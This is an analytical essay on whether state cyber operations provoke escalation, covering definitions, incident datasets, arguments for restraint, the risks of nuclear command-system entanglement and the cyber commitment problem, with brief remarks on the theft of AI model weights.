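# Do cyber operations provoke escalation between states? The evidence, and what it implies for stolen AI model weights

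## What counts as a cyber operation and what counts as escalation

A cyber operation is an intrusion into another party's computer systems, or interference with them, by a state or on a state's behalf. The United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea conduct many of them, in peacetime and in war, and most draw no armed response. Political scientists and military planners have long argued over whether one state's hacking will some day lead another to retaliate more forcefully and pull both into a crisis. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) still ranked the question among the most debated in the field. The question now also applies to advanced AI models, which a state might steal from the companies that trained them.

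The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions. Two scholars can agree on every event in an exchange between two states and still differ on whether it escalated.

### Espionage, disruption and degradation

Cyber espionage copies information and leaves the system working, as when Russia got into the networks of the US Defense Department in 2008. Disruption briefly hinders a system. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, for instance, floods of junk traffic hit Turkish state banks and government websites. Degradation damages or destroys a system's function. The usual example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz.

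In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen sorted 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 into these groups: 148 cases of espionage, 89 of disruption and 35 of degradation. Most of these cyber "attacks" were therefore spying.

The boundaries between types of cyber operation are less clear than the counts suggest. In 2015, a cyber attack that investigators attributed to Russia cut electricity to 225,000 customers in Ukraine. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) notes that power returned within hours, though the energy companies ran at limited capacity for some time afterwards. The attack could count as disruption because it was brief, or as degradation because it impaired the companies' operations. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) reserves its closest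 category, sabotage, for "irreparable destruction", which would exclude a blackout that engineers can reverse. It also classifies theft for financial gain separately from espionage.

Researchers also differ on what to count as one event. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) counts each successful breach as an incident. Valeriano and Jensen count a whole operation once, even if it contains thousands or millions of smaller incidents. This choice sets the denominator for any estimate of how often cyber operations escalate.

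Espionage and attack also begin in the same way. Borghard and Lonergan explain that both require the intruder to find a flaw and get in through it, and that an intruder who maps a network to read its traffic learns a good deal about which machines to switch off. A defender who discovers the intrusion may be unable to tell its purpose. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on a possible crisis between the United States and China, describes how a state could mistake intelligence gathering for preparation to attack, and strike first.

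### Escalation and the routes to it

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. More violence doesn't count as escalation unless it crosses such a threshold, so an air force that doubles its raids against the same sort of target may not have escalated.

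By RAND's definition, an act can be escalation even if only one side sees it that way. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence site because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major step up, so it counted as escalation regardless of what NATO intended.

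A state can escalate within cyberspace by answering a cyber operation with a more intense or more damaging one. It can also escalate outside cyberspace, most importantly by using military force. Scholars call this cross-domain escalation.

RAND distinguishes between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government knows that a step will intensify the conflict and takes it anyway, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a line, as when the advance of United Nations forces into North Korea in 1950 brought China into the war. It is accidental when nobody intended the act, as when a crew bombs the wrong target or, in a cyber operation, code written for one network spreads into another.

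The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A threat of punishment may deter a government that is considering escalation, but it does little to stop one that doesn't realize it is escalating. For that case, RAND recommends finding out where the opponent's thresholds lie and making one's own clear. To prevent accidents, the study recommends training and firm control over one's own forces.

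### One blackout, three replies

Suppose hackers working for one state, Red, break into a power company in another, Blue, and leave a city without electricity for six hours. Nobody dies. Blue's intelligence services work out who did it, which specialists call attribution. Blue's government could then break into a Red power company and cause a blackout of the same size and length, impose sanctions, or bomb the building where the hackers work. Which of these responses would count as escalation?

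| What one counts as escalation | Equal blackout in Red | Sanctions on Red | Bombs on the hackers' building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cyber response more severe than the original | No | No | Outside the measure |
| Military force in answer to a cyber operation | No | No | Yes |
| Crossing a line that either side thinks significant | Only if Red or Blue sees it that way | Only if Red or Blue sees it that way | Almost certainly |

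Valeriano and Jensen compare the severity of a cyber operation with the severity of the cyber response to it. This is a sensible way to test whether cyber operations provoke more severe ones, but it leaves out military responses such as bombing, which are the most dangerous. Borghard and Lonergan count a response as cross-domain escalation only if it involves physical force, so their definition includes bombing but excludes sanctions.

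RAND's test is the broadest and the hardest to apply, because it depends on what people in Red and Blue believe. Replies in kind often don't count as escalation under this test. When the Allies answered German gas attacks with gas in the First World War, neither side seems to have regarded the reply as much of a further step. Blue's blackout might not count either, unless Red's leaders regard their own grid as off limits.

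It is debatable whether even an air strike counts as escalation. Israel struck Hamas cyber operatives from the air in 2019, and Borghard and Lonergan accept that this was force in response to a cyber operation. But they add that the force was limited and did not escalate the overall conflict. The same event can therefore be cited as evidence of cross-domain retaliation and of no wider escalation.

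In *What Is Escalation*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) examined the actions leaders took in 475 international crises and estimated which kinds tend to lengthen a crisis and which tend to shorten it. By this measure, Blue's bomb would count as de-escalatory if strikes like it usually shortened crises. They also report that, after most of a century, experts have no agreed theory of what escalation is or what triggers it. RAND's definition is the most useful one available, mainly because it allows for a government misjudging how others will see its act.

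### Retaliation is not the same as escalation

A state retaliates when it responds to an act against it, and escalates when it raises the conflict to a higher level. It can do either without the other. A government that is losing may escalate without a new provocation, and one that has been attacked may retaliate at the same level or a lower one.

Of the 272 cyber operations in Valeriano and Jensen's data, 89, or about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were low-level, such as website defacements, and a response was seldom more severe than the original operation. About a third of the operations therefore led to escalation if any retaliation counts, but very few did if escalation requires a rise in severity.

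Survey results also depend on what counts as escalation. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano asked roughly 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel whether an imaginary country in a crisis should de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate. About 10 percent chose escalation and 44 percent chose a proportional response, so counting both as escalation would change the finding from restraint to majority support for escalation.

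Separating proportional responses from escalatory ones requires judgement, though. Jensen and Valeriano's "proportional" options included a show of military force, while Douglass and colleagues list a show of force as escalatory.

### A low rate is not a zero risk

The claim that cyber attacks rarely escalate is about how often escalation has happened. Even if no cyber attack had ever escalated, that would not prove they cannot cause a war, which is a claim about what is possible.

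The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes version 2.0 of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which contains 433 incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Even if none of them led to a war, the chance of war per incident could have been as high as 0.7 percent, or about one in 145. If each incident had independently carried that chance, there would still have been a 5 percent probability that none of the 433 led to a war.

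Small chances also add up. The dataset averages roughly twenty incidents a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one war over twenty years would be about a third.

The more serious difficulty is that real operations differ in severity. The compilers score severity from one, for probing, to ten, for massive loss of life, and they found nothing above six. Restraint after operations at levels one to six is weak evidence about what a government would do after one at level eight.

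Borghard and Lonergan think the risks of escalation are exaggerated, but they call a slide from a cyber exchange into unwanted conflict a "low-probability, high-consequent event" and expect the danger to be greatest where the stakes are high and one side wants to escalate. Healey and Jervis are more worried about the trend in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). In a version for the Atlantic Council, they wrote that cyber conflict had not yet led to a traditional armed attack but that this might not last. It would also be a mistake to judge how likely a war is from a plausible story about how a hack might start one.

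The low rate is least reassuring for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn a government of attack and carry its launch orders. Some of these systems also serve non-nuclear purposes, which scholars call entanglement, so an attack on one use also affects the other. If the power line Blue switched off also fed a radar Red uses to watch for nuclear missiles, Red might see the start of a nuclear strike where Blue intended an equal response to a blackout.

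Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Stealing them is espionage by the definitions above, because the owner's copy keeps working, but the owner's government could still regard the theft as an escalation.

### Three kinds of evidence and three positions

Researchers use incident datasets to find out how often and in what way states have responded to known operations, but these datasets omit secret operations and crises that never happened. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a scenario, such as one with a cyber attack and one without, to learn whether that single difference changes what people would favour. In a wargame, players act as leaders who must respond to each other over several moves. This can show how people reason in an unprecedented crisis, including one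 that involves nuclear weapons, though the players know that nobody will die.

A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, objected that the research designs in Jensen and Valeriano's survey work could not show whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. It called claims that they do "extrapolations rather than direct findings". The objection is fair on this point, because a respondent's preference for a milder option does not prove that the option would calm the opponent.

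In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to some scholars reasoning from theories of nuclear stability and others from the record of cyber incidents.

Borghard and Lonergan, among others, argue that cyber operations rarely provoke escalation, largely because the operations have limited effects and states have good reasons to hold back.

Those who stress the nuclear danger argue that an intrusion into the wrong system, especially one tied to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), could start a crisis that neither government intended.

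Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations may relieve pressure between rivals in some situations and start a conflict in others.

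## The case that cyber operations rarely provoke escalation

In a 2019 article, Borghard and Lonergan argued that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation, mainly for technical reasons, so they don't attribute the lack of escalation so far to luck. They later developed the argument in a book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), which is cited as Lonergan and Lonergan because Erica Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan. They accept that a leader's interests, appetite for risk and misjudgements also matter, but they think technology severely limits a leader's options for cyber retaliation.

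### Four obstacles to hitting back

A government that has suffered a damaging cyber attack may be unable to answer with a worse one. Some malware works on only one kind of system, so it can't be redirected at a new target as easily as a bomb can. Stuxnet spread to computers around the world but did damage only at Natanz, because its makers had built it for the Siemens controllers there. Attackers also need a way into the network, and the networks most worth attacking, such as those that run power grids, often have no connection to the internet. Getting in may take an agent on site or a tampered component. Borghard and Lonergan cite an estimate that gathering the intelligence for an operation can take a hundred times the resources of the operation itself.

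Tools and footholds also don't last, since a defender can sometimes fix a vulnerability within minutes. General Paul Nakasone, who led US Cyber Command at the time, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months, while a guided bomb stays usable for five years or more. A government in a sudden crisis may therefore be able to attack only the systems it is already inside. After each exchange, both sides need time to find new ways in. Borghard and Lonergan expect these pauses to let tempers cool and give diplomats a chance.

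This obstacle disappears if a state has already broken into its rival's critical systems and kept its access. States evidently try to do this, as reports in 2018 described Russian malware in US critical infrastructure. Borghard and Lonergan answer that defenders may find such footholds before a crisis, and that an attacker would struggle to replace them once the exchange had begun. That seems right for a long series of attacks, but it is less reassuring about a single heavy attack, for which one surviving foothold might be enough. The obstacle would also shrink if finding flaws became much faster than repairing them.

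Borghard and Lonergan acknowledge that a government set on escalating but lacking cyber options might use missiles instead. They think this unlikely because a single cyber attack seldom does enough damage to provoke such a response, so much of their case depends on how much harm cyber operations can do.

Borghard and Lonergan think cyber operations do little damage by military standards. The operations act on data, and victims can usually undo the effects. For a worst case, they look at Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012, some of them for weeks. Of the 159 people the storm killed there, directly or indirectly, about 50 died because of the long power cuts. A cyber attack that caused a blackout of the same size and length might kill as many people. They consider that minor compared with the toll of even limited military operations.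 The financial damage can be serious. NotPetya, malware that spread across the world in 2017, cost an estimated $10 billion, but the countries it hit did not treat it as an act of war.

Sandy is only a rough guide to a cyberattack on the grid, because an attacker could strike again during repairs and the attack could be taken for the start of an invasion. Borghard and Lonergan doubt that even the most capable states could sustain damaging attacks on several strategic targets, though a campaign that did so would prove them wrong. Uncertainty about an operation's effects may deter a cautious leader, but it also means an operation that goes ahead can do more damage than its planners intended.

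Governments may also disagree about what counts as a small effect. Borghard and Lonergan call this a legitimate concern and recommend arrangements like the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to discuss cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a Cold War-era channel. Such a channel helps only if each government believes what the other says.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in 2013 that cyber attacks rarely change the balance of power unless armed force follows to exploit the temporary damage. The first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave this some support. Erica Lonergan points out in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (2022) that an attack on Viasat, a satellite internet company that served the Ukrainian military, had only a passing effect and did not seriously impair the army's communications. Gartzke and Jon Lindsay have also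 argued that cyberspace favours deception over offence, a claim that Valeriano and Jensen take up in their Cato Institute paper. If cyber attacks add so little to military power, a government gains little by striking first and has less to fear from a rival's first strike. By this argument, a cyber attack could still matter if it disabled an air-defence network just before a bombing raid, because the bombers could do lasting damage during the brief disruption.

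A state with an effective cyber capability may still choose not to use it. Using it can show the victim how the attackers got in. The attackers then lose both the tool and their access, which may have been supplying valuable intelligence. Borghard and Lonergan therefore expect governments to weigh what an attack would achieve against the intelligence they would lose. They concede that the calculation changes when the stakes are high enough, or when a leader expects to lose the access anyway and decides to use it first. The second case is more worrying, because defenders are likely to search their networks hardest during a crisis.

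Borghard and Lonergan think leaders will rarely order military force in reply to a cyber operation, because cyber operations haven't produced the violence that makes a public demand revenge. Besides the Israeli strike on Hamas, they found one exception, a US drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015. In both cases the target was an armed group with little ability to escalate in return. The later book states that no cyber attack had led a state to respond with military force, which is true only if one excludes those two cases. A cyber attack that killed many people would properly test this part of the argument, as would an attack on a government that distinguishes less sharply between physical destruction and other kinds of harm.

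### Secrecy and the choice not to respond

The Lonergans argue that secrecy more often helps prevent escalation than causes it, although strategists often worry that a victim that can't tell who attacked it may blame the wrong state or assume the worst. If the public doesn't know about an attack, or the attacker can plausibly deny it, the victim's leaders can let it pass without looking weak. Identifying the attacker also takes time, and a government may not want to reveal the intelligence that would justify a forceful reply.

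Erica Lonergan cites Iran's response to the United States' withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 as an example. Experts worried that Iran would attack Americans in the Middle East. Within a day, observers noticed more Iranian cyber activity, but most of it seemed to be reconnaissance and probing for weaknesses. Lonergan reads this as an ambiguous response that allowed both sides to avoid further escalation.

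Leaders have this freedom only while the secret is kept. In Gambrill and Schroeder's *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (2022), a collection of expert views, Justin Key Canfil argues that victims are increasingly willing to accuse a state publicly and don't need courtroom proof to do so. Once a security company or a newspaper has named the culprit, a leader who would rather ignore the attack may have to respond. Deception can also lead a victim to retaliate against an innocent country. In 2019 and 2020, a group linked to the Chinese government posed as Iranian while hacking Israel.

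### Hacking in place of bombing

A state that feels it must act may choose a cyber operation over an armed attack. Valeriano and Jensen describe cyber operations as a release valve in a crisis. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet, Russia flooded Turkish networks with junk traffic, a response Valeriano and Jensen prefer to missile strikes on Turkish bases. Lonergan makes a similar point about Iran, which answered US sanctions in 2012 and 2013 by flooding American banks with traffic. This let Iran retaliate while avoiding a military confrontation it probably didn't want.

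It is hard to know how often hacking has replaced force. Russia might not have fired on Turkey, a NATO member, even if it had been unable to disrupt Turkish banks. The case that hacking did replace force is stronger where a government had a military option ready and dropped it, as the United States did with its planned air strikes on Iran in 2019.

A government that chooses a cyber operation can also signal to the other side that it wants to avoid a larger fight. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* calls this accommodative signalling. When the Biden administration bombed targets in Iraq and Syria, it sent long-range bombers from the United States, probably to show its reach. It also reportedly carried out cyber operations, perhaps to act without confronting Iran directly.

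The argument that cyber operations signal restraint is hard to reconcile with the argument from secrecy. A signal works only if the other government notices the operation, knows who was behind it and takes it as a sign of restraint. The easier an operation is to deny, the less likely it is to meet all three conditions. Iran's probing in 2018 is a doubtful example of a signal, because Lonergan can only suggest that Iran may have wanted the Americans to find it.

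### Limits that nobody negotiated

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, put more weight on what states gain by holding back. They start from "agreed battle", a term the Cold War nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used for a conflict in which both sides observe limits they may never have discussed. They think a similar arrangement, which they call "agreed competition", has developed in cyberspace.

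Rival states are constantly connected through networks, so a state can build up an advantage through many small operations without crossing a border. Without going to war, China has taken data on the F-35 fighter, and North Korea has stolen money through the banking system SWIFT to soften the effect of sanctions. A state that went further and caused damage equivalent to an armed attack would risk a long, expensive cyber conflict with few lasting gains. It would also give its victim grounds to use conventional weapons in self-defence under the United Nations Charter.

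In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019), Fischerkeller and Harknett set the lower limit of this competition at inactivity and the upper limit at the effects of an armed attack. They say states already understand these limits but are still working out which acts are acceptable within them. The competition is "agreed" in this sense even though victims may object to particular acts. The United States, for example, has never accepted Chinese theft of intellectual property or Russian interference in its elections.

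Researchers have to infer the agreement from states' behaviour. States might stay below the level of armed attack because they recognise a shared limit, or because they lack the means or a reason to do more, and their behaviour would look much the same either way. The two explanations could be distinguished only when a state had both the means and a strong reason to cross the limit. If fear of a conventional military reply also helps keep states below the limit, past restraint is no evidence that crossing it would be safe.

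Fischerkeller and Harknett name three ways the arrangement could break down. A state might try to make very disruptive operations normal. Rivals might misjudge which operations the other will tolerate. Or one side might keep losing, see its power decline, and decide that armed conflict is better than continuing to lose. In Lawfare, Miller and Pollard (2019) accept that rivals can learn each other's limits through repeated moves, but dispute the idea of an agreed competition confined to cyberspace.

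Researchers who expect restraint also disagree about policy. Fischerkeller and Harknett support persistent engagement, the US Cyber Command policy of continuously contesting adversaries' operations, and expect it to make the limits on cyber conflict clearer. Valeriano and Jensen fear that pre-emptive operations would change the rules that have kept cyber conflict mild. Erica Lonergan noted in 2022 that four years of the more active policy had not brought the escalation its critics feared. This is evidence against the stronger warnings, but four years is a short period.

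The Lonergans do not count spying as an "offensive" operation unless an attack follows, and they say that states tacitly accept it. In *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), a chapter of their book, they found little evidence that espionage campaigns cause escalation in US rivalry with China and Russia. They therefore expect calm after espionage mainly because governments tolerate it, and a government could stop tolerating a particular kind of theft even if the technology stayed the same.

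### Rarely escalating is not the same as calming a crisis

The arguments so far support the claim that cyber operations seldom lead to escalation. Some scholars make the stronger claim that they help calm crises. In the exchange that Gambrill and Schroeder published, Erica Lonergan said there was "emerging evidence" for this effect, which she attributed to the operations' lack of physical violence and to their ambiguity, which gives a crisis time to pass.

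Fischerkeller disagreed, although his own theory predicts restraint. He accepted that cyber operations are safe in day-to-day competition, but said there was no empirical evidence that they are safe in a militarized crisis, when leaders already think war may be close. He thought they were probably unsafe then, because crisis pressures and the nature of cyber operations could together raise the risk of unintended escalation. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2022), he warned that an operation meant as a way out of a crisis could make it worse.

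Fischerkeller's argument is stronger. Slow preparation, small effects and the value of intelligence are reasons why a cyber operation might not worsen a crisis much, but they don't show that it would ease one. To ease a crisis, the opponent would have to see the operation as a substitute for force rather than preparation for it, and an opponent expecting an attack has good reason to suspect preparation. Lonergan herself advises the United States to avoid cyber operations during a crisis if they could look like the prelude to a military strike, and to explain the purpose of any it must carry out.

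### The exception the Lonergans allow

The Lonergans make an exception for operations that affect the digital systems on which military forces depend, from fighter jets to nuclear command and control. Even an operation whose direct effect is minor and brief could lead to escalation if the victim fears for weapons it is relying on. They think this is more likely once a war has begun, when threats to important forces are much more pressing. They urge governments to be more open about such operations and to make the systems harder to hack.

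Even here, they expect a cyber operation to be less dangerous than other attacks on the same target. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* similarly describes cyber operations as less dangerous than direct strikes on nuclear forces or the use of anti-satellite weapons, but warns that using ambiguous cyber operations as signals in a nuclear crisis could do more harm than good.

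The exception is narrow, but it affects the most important part of the argument. The comparison with Hurricane Sandy and the cost of NotPetya both measure damage, but a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system will worry less about the damage so far than about whether its weapons will still work.

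## The case that intrusions can cause a nuclear crisis nobody intended

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains how an intrusion into the wrong network could push two nuclear powers towards a war that neither wants. James Acton co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, describe a different danger, an intrusion that the victim never finds. The case for restraint draws on these two scholars' doubts about cyber attacks, but they treat nuclear command as the big exception. Both papers rely mostly on deduction from incentives, although some of the facts they start from are well documented.

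### Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

Until the mid-1980s, the US used its early-warning satellites only to detect the launch of nuclear-armed missiles. They have since taken on conventional tasks as well, according to a study by Acton quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of triggering defences against non-nuclear ballistic missiles. An enemy firing conventional missiles at American bases therefore has a reason to interfere with the satellites, even if it does not intend to use nuclear weapons.

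Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks" and gives four reasons why they are becoming more likely or more harmful. Anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons have improved. The United States relies more on shared systems for nuclear command, and Russia and China probably do too. The United States also reduced its backup systems after the Cold War to save money. All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on an enemy's command and warning systems.

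Even a government that wanted to separate its nuclear networks from its conventional ones would find it hard. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and Acton points out that the two kinds of network may connect at these weapons.

The best evidence of entanglement concerns the United States, because Russia and China publish much less about their systems. It is also uncertain how exposed the shared systems are to hackers. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) wrote that early-warning radars and satellites appear vulnerable to anti-satellite weapons, precise conventional weapons and, "perhaps", cyber weapons.

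### The pressure to use weapons before losing them

A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them first. Strategists call this crisis instability. Acton thinks a government in this position would be more likely to use a few weapons, to frighten its opponent into backing down, than to attempt a disarming strike of its own. It might instead issue nuclear threats or move its mobile missiles out of their bases, which would still raise the chance of nuclear use later.

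Hacking could add to this fear in two ways. Spies inside a command network might learn where mobile missiles are hidden and perhaps track them continuously, which satellites in low orbit can't do. Saboteurs might delay launch orders while bombs and missiles destroyed the weapons on the ground. Strategists call attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces counterforce.

Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" for an entire nuclear arsenal fanciful. He expects a "pause button" at best, because nuclear states probably have several command systems and could, given time, find ways to send a launch order without electronics. But the pressure to fire first depends on what the potential victim believes, so a cyber weapon that wouldn't work can still create that pressure.

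Some evidence suggests that the fear is real. Two Chinese scholars whom Acton cites, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, reported that analysts in China were acutely aware that hackers might get into the country's nuclear command system. Russian experts disagreed. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, thought the command systems were too isolated to hack, while another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. This evidence covers only analysts, and leaders may think differently.

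Cyber attacks are also harder to rule out than missile attacks. Early-warning systems have raised false alarms about incoming missiles, but such an alarm ends when nothing arrives. Sabotage of a command system might show no sign until somebody tried to launch. A government that knows this could suspect an attack without evidence, and in a crisis it might blame enemy hackers for a failure caused by a worn-out component. Its technicians would have a motive to agree if they would otherwise be blamed.

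Such fears could do harm even in peacetime. A government might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, in case hackers used the locks to block an authorised launch. It might also allow more junior officers to launch without an order from the capital. Either step would make an unauthorised launch more likely. Acton presents these as steps a worried state could take and doesn't cite a state that has taken them because of hacking.

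### Three ways to misread an intrusion

Acton adds three mechanisms that could apply even to a government that does not fear losing its whole arsenal. In each, the government wrongly concludes that its opponent is attacking its nuclear forces.

A state that finds malware in its nuclear systems might mistake espionage for an attack. Nuclear rivals have a defensive reason to spy on each other's forces, since each wants to know if the other is preparing to launch. But it takes time to work out what malware does, and leaders in a crisis may have to decide sooner. Even if analysts quickly establish that the code can only spy, the intruder could send more harmful code through the same opening until the defenders close it.

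Espionage can alarm a state even when the state correctly recognises it as espionage. A state that hides its missiles from satellites rarely learns whether the camouflage has worked. But if it finds an intruder in its command network, it knows that some of its defences have failed, and it may fear that the opponent is collecting targets for a strike.

Malware might also spread into nuclear systems from a conventional network. Malware can travel far beyond its target, as Stuxnet did. To prevent this, attackers need to know how the target connects to other networks, which is harder to find out than what stands next to a building. They usually can't test the malware on the real target, because the victim could discover and disable it. Acton cites no case of malware reaching a nuclear command network by this route.

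The remaining mistake is to blame the opponent for a third party's operation, which has a partial precedent. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The case shows that officials expecting a war can blame the wrong party, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Acton doesn't suggest that the mistake came close to causing nuclear use.

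### How it might happen in a war over the Baltic states

Suppose Russia invades the Baltic states. NATO has few troops there and plans to send reinforcements quickly, so Russia fires conventional missiles at the ports and airfields those reinforcements will use. US satellites detect the launches and alert missile defences. Russian hackers break into a ground station that handles the satellites' data and delay the warnings, so that more missiles get through.

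American technicians notice the delay and find the malware. Because the same satellites would detect a nuclear attack on the United States, officials in Washington have to consider whether Russia is weakening missile defences to prepare for such an attack. Acton calls this error "misinterpreted warning". Washington sends its nuclear bombers to scattered airfields and warns Moscow. Russian leaders, who thought they had interfered with a conventional defence, now see the United States preparing its nuclear forces. If they fear a disarming strike, they have a reason to strike first.

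Each of the three misreadings could occur in the same war. The hackers might only have been copying data to see whether the United States was preparing a nuclear launch. They might have attacked a supply network, and the malware then spread to the ground station. Or China might have planted the malware a year earlier for a possible war of its own, and the United States might have blamed Russia because the two were at war.

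The United States could make the same kind of mistake in its own attacks. Acton expects that it would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to buy time for reinforcements, because it has so few troops in the region. In a war with China, the danger would be greater if China planned to launch its missiles before incoming warheads landed, which it appeared to be considering when he wrote. China would then depend on early warning to save its missiles, so an attack on its radars could make it fear losing them.

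The early steps of this scenario have more support than the later ones. The satellites do serve both purposes, and in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, the United States raised the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks opponents may dismiss it as bluster. The idea that Russian hackers could get into the ground station is a guess. The American and Russian reactions are inferred from what each government would have reason to fear, and Acton cites no case of a government putting nuclear forces on alert because it found malware.

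There is also some evidence against the later steps. Schneider says people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, based on Cold War incidents and a wargame she ran with Schechter and Shaffer, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023).

To lower the risk, Acton would require presidential approval for any US operation that directly affected another state's nuclear forces or warning systems. The president would also have to see at least one option that left those systems alone. Acton also suggests that states could agree not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Inspectors could not verify such a promise in the usual way, but a state might keep it for fear that its rival would detect an intrusion and respond in kind.

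### The exploit that cannot be revealed

Gartzke and Lindsay are less sure that discovering an intrusion leads to escalation. A government that learns its nuclear forces are weaker than it thought might decide to compromise. They worry more about a government that doesn't know its forces are weaker than it thinks.

Gartzke and Lindsay consider cyber operations "far better suited for winning than warning" because an exploit, a working means of using a flaw to enter or manipulate a system, loses its value once the victim knows enough to fix the flaw. By contrast, a state can show off its nuclear missiles without losing much, because knowing about a missile doesn't stop it. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign officers.

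A simple bargaining example with illustrative numbers shows why this could matter in a crisis. States A and B are in a dispute over something worth 1 to each of them. They can divide it or go to war, in which case each would suffer losses worth 0.1. A has secretly got into B's nuclear command system and puts its own chance of winning at 0.8. B, unaware of this, puts A's chance at 0.5.

A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will not settle for less. B thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war and will offer A at most 0.6. No division is acceptable to both.

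If B accepted A's estimate, it would expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war and would offer up to 0.9. Any deal giving A between 0.7 and 0.9 would suit both. But if A revealed the flaw to prove its advantage, B would fix it, A's chance of winning would fall back to 0.5, and they would settle on a share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. A therefore expects more from keeping quiet and fighting than from telling B. If A only hints that it has an exploit, B can't tell the hint from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. B could promise to leave the flaw open in return for a deal, but A would have no reason to believe it.

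A deal is possible only if the gap between the two estimates is no larger than the combined cost of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. If war cost each side 0.2, for a combined cost of 0.4, A would accept 0.6 and B would offer up to 0.7, so they could settle. A nuclear war would cost far more, so the example is less alarming than it looks.

The commitment problem is still dangerous if A believes the exploit would also protect it from most of B's retaliation. B thinks a war would ruin both of them, so it refuses to concede and expects A to back down, which A knows it doesn't need to do. Both would prefer some deal to war, but B sees no reason to offer one. Gartzke and Lindsay describe such a crisis as a game of chicken, in which each side raises the risk of war, hoping the other will give way.

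They think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state is more likely to get in unnoticed and has a better chance of destroying a small arsenal before the weaker one can retaliate. If the weaker state finds the intrusion but can't remove it, it may give in or fire while it still can. If it fixes the flaw, the military balance returns to what it was, but the weaker state has learned something about its opponent's intentions, and the crisis may still get worse.

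Evidence that states plan such operations comes mainly from a US Cold War programme called Canopy Wing. Gartzke and Lindsay describe documents about it that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a source in NATO. The documents listed ways to cut Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders by imitating commanders' voices with computers. The details are sketchy, and the methods were electronic warfare and physical attack, since the programme predates modern hacking. The East German discovery also shows that such programmes don't always stay secret.

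Nobody has shown that a secret exploit ever caused a nuclear crisis. This is weak evidence either way, because an exploit that went unused in a past crisis might still be secret. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Lindsay describes 21 routes from cyber operations to nuclear escalation. He considers the commitment problem the most dangerous because leaders could escalate this way while thinking clearly, whereas most of the other routes require confusion, panic or error. He rates only four of the 21 as plausible and stresses that all are very unlikely. Gartzke and Lindsay likewise say that these operations slightly raise a risk that is still tiny, but they think even a slight increase matters when the outcome could be nuclear war.

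### Hacking in self-defence

States may also break into each other's networks to protect themselves. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) applies an old idea from international relations, the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe. According to a review in Lawfare, the book argues that a state that wants to be able to attack has to get into foreign networks in advance, and a state that wants the best defence has to get in too, to see what its rivals are preparing. Each side intrudes and treats the other's intrusions as a threat.

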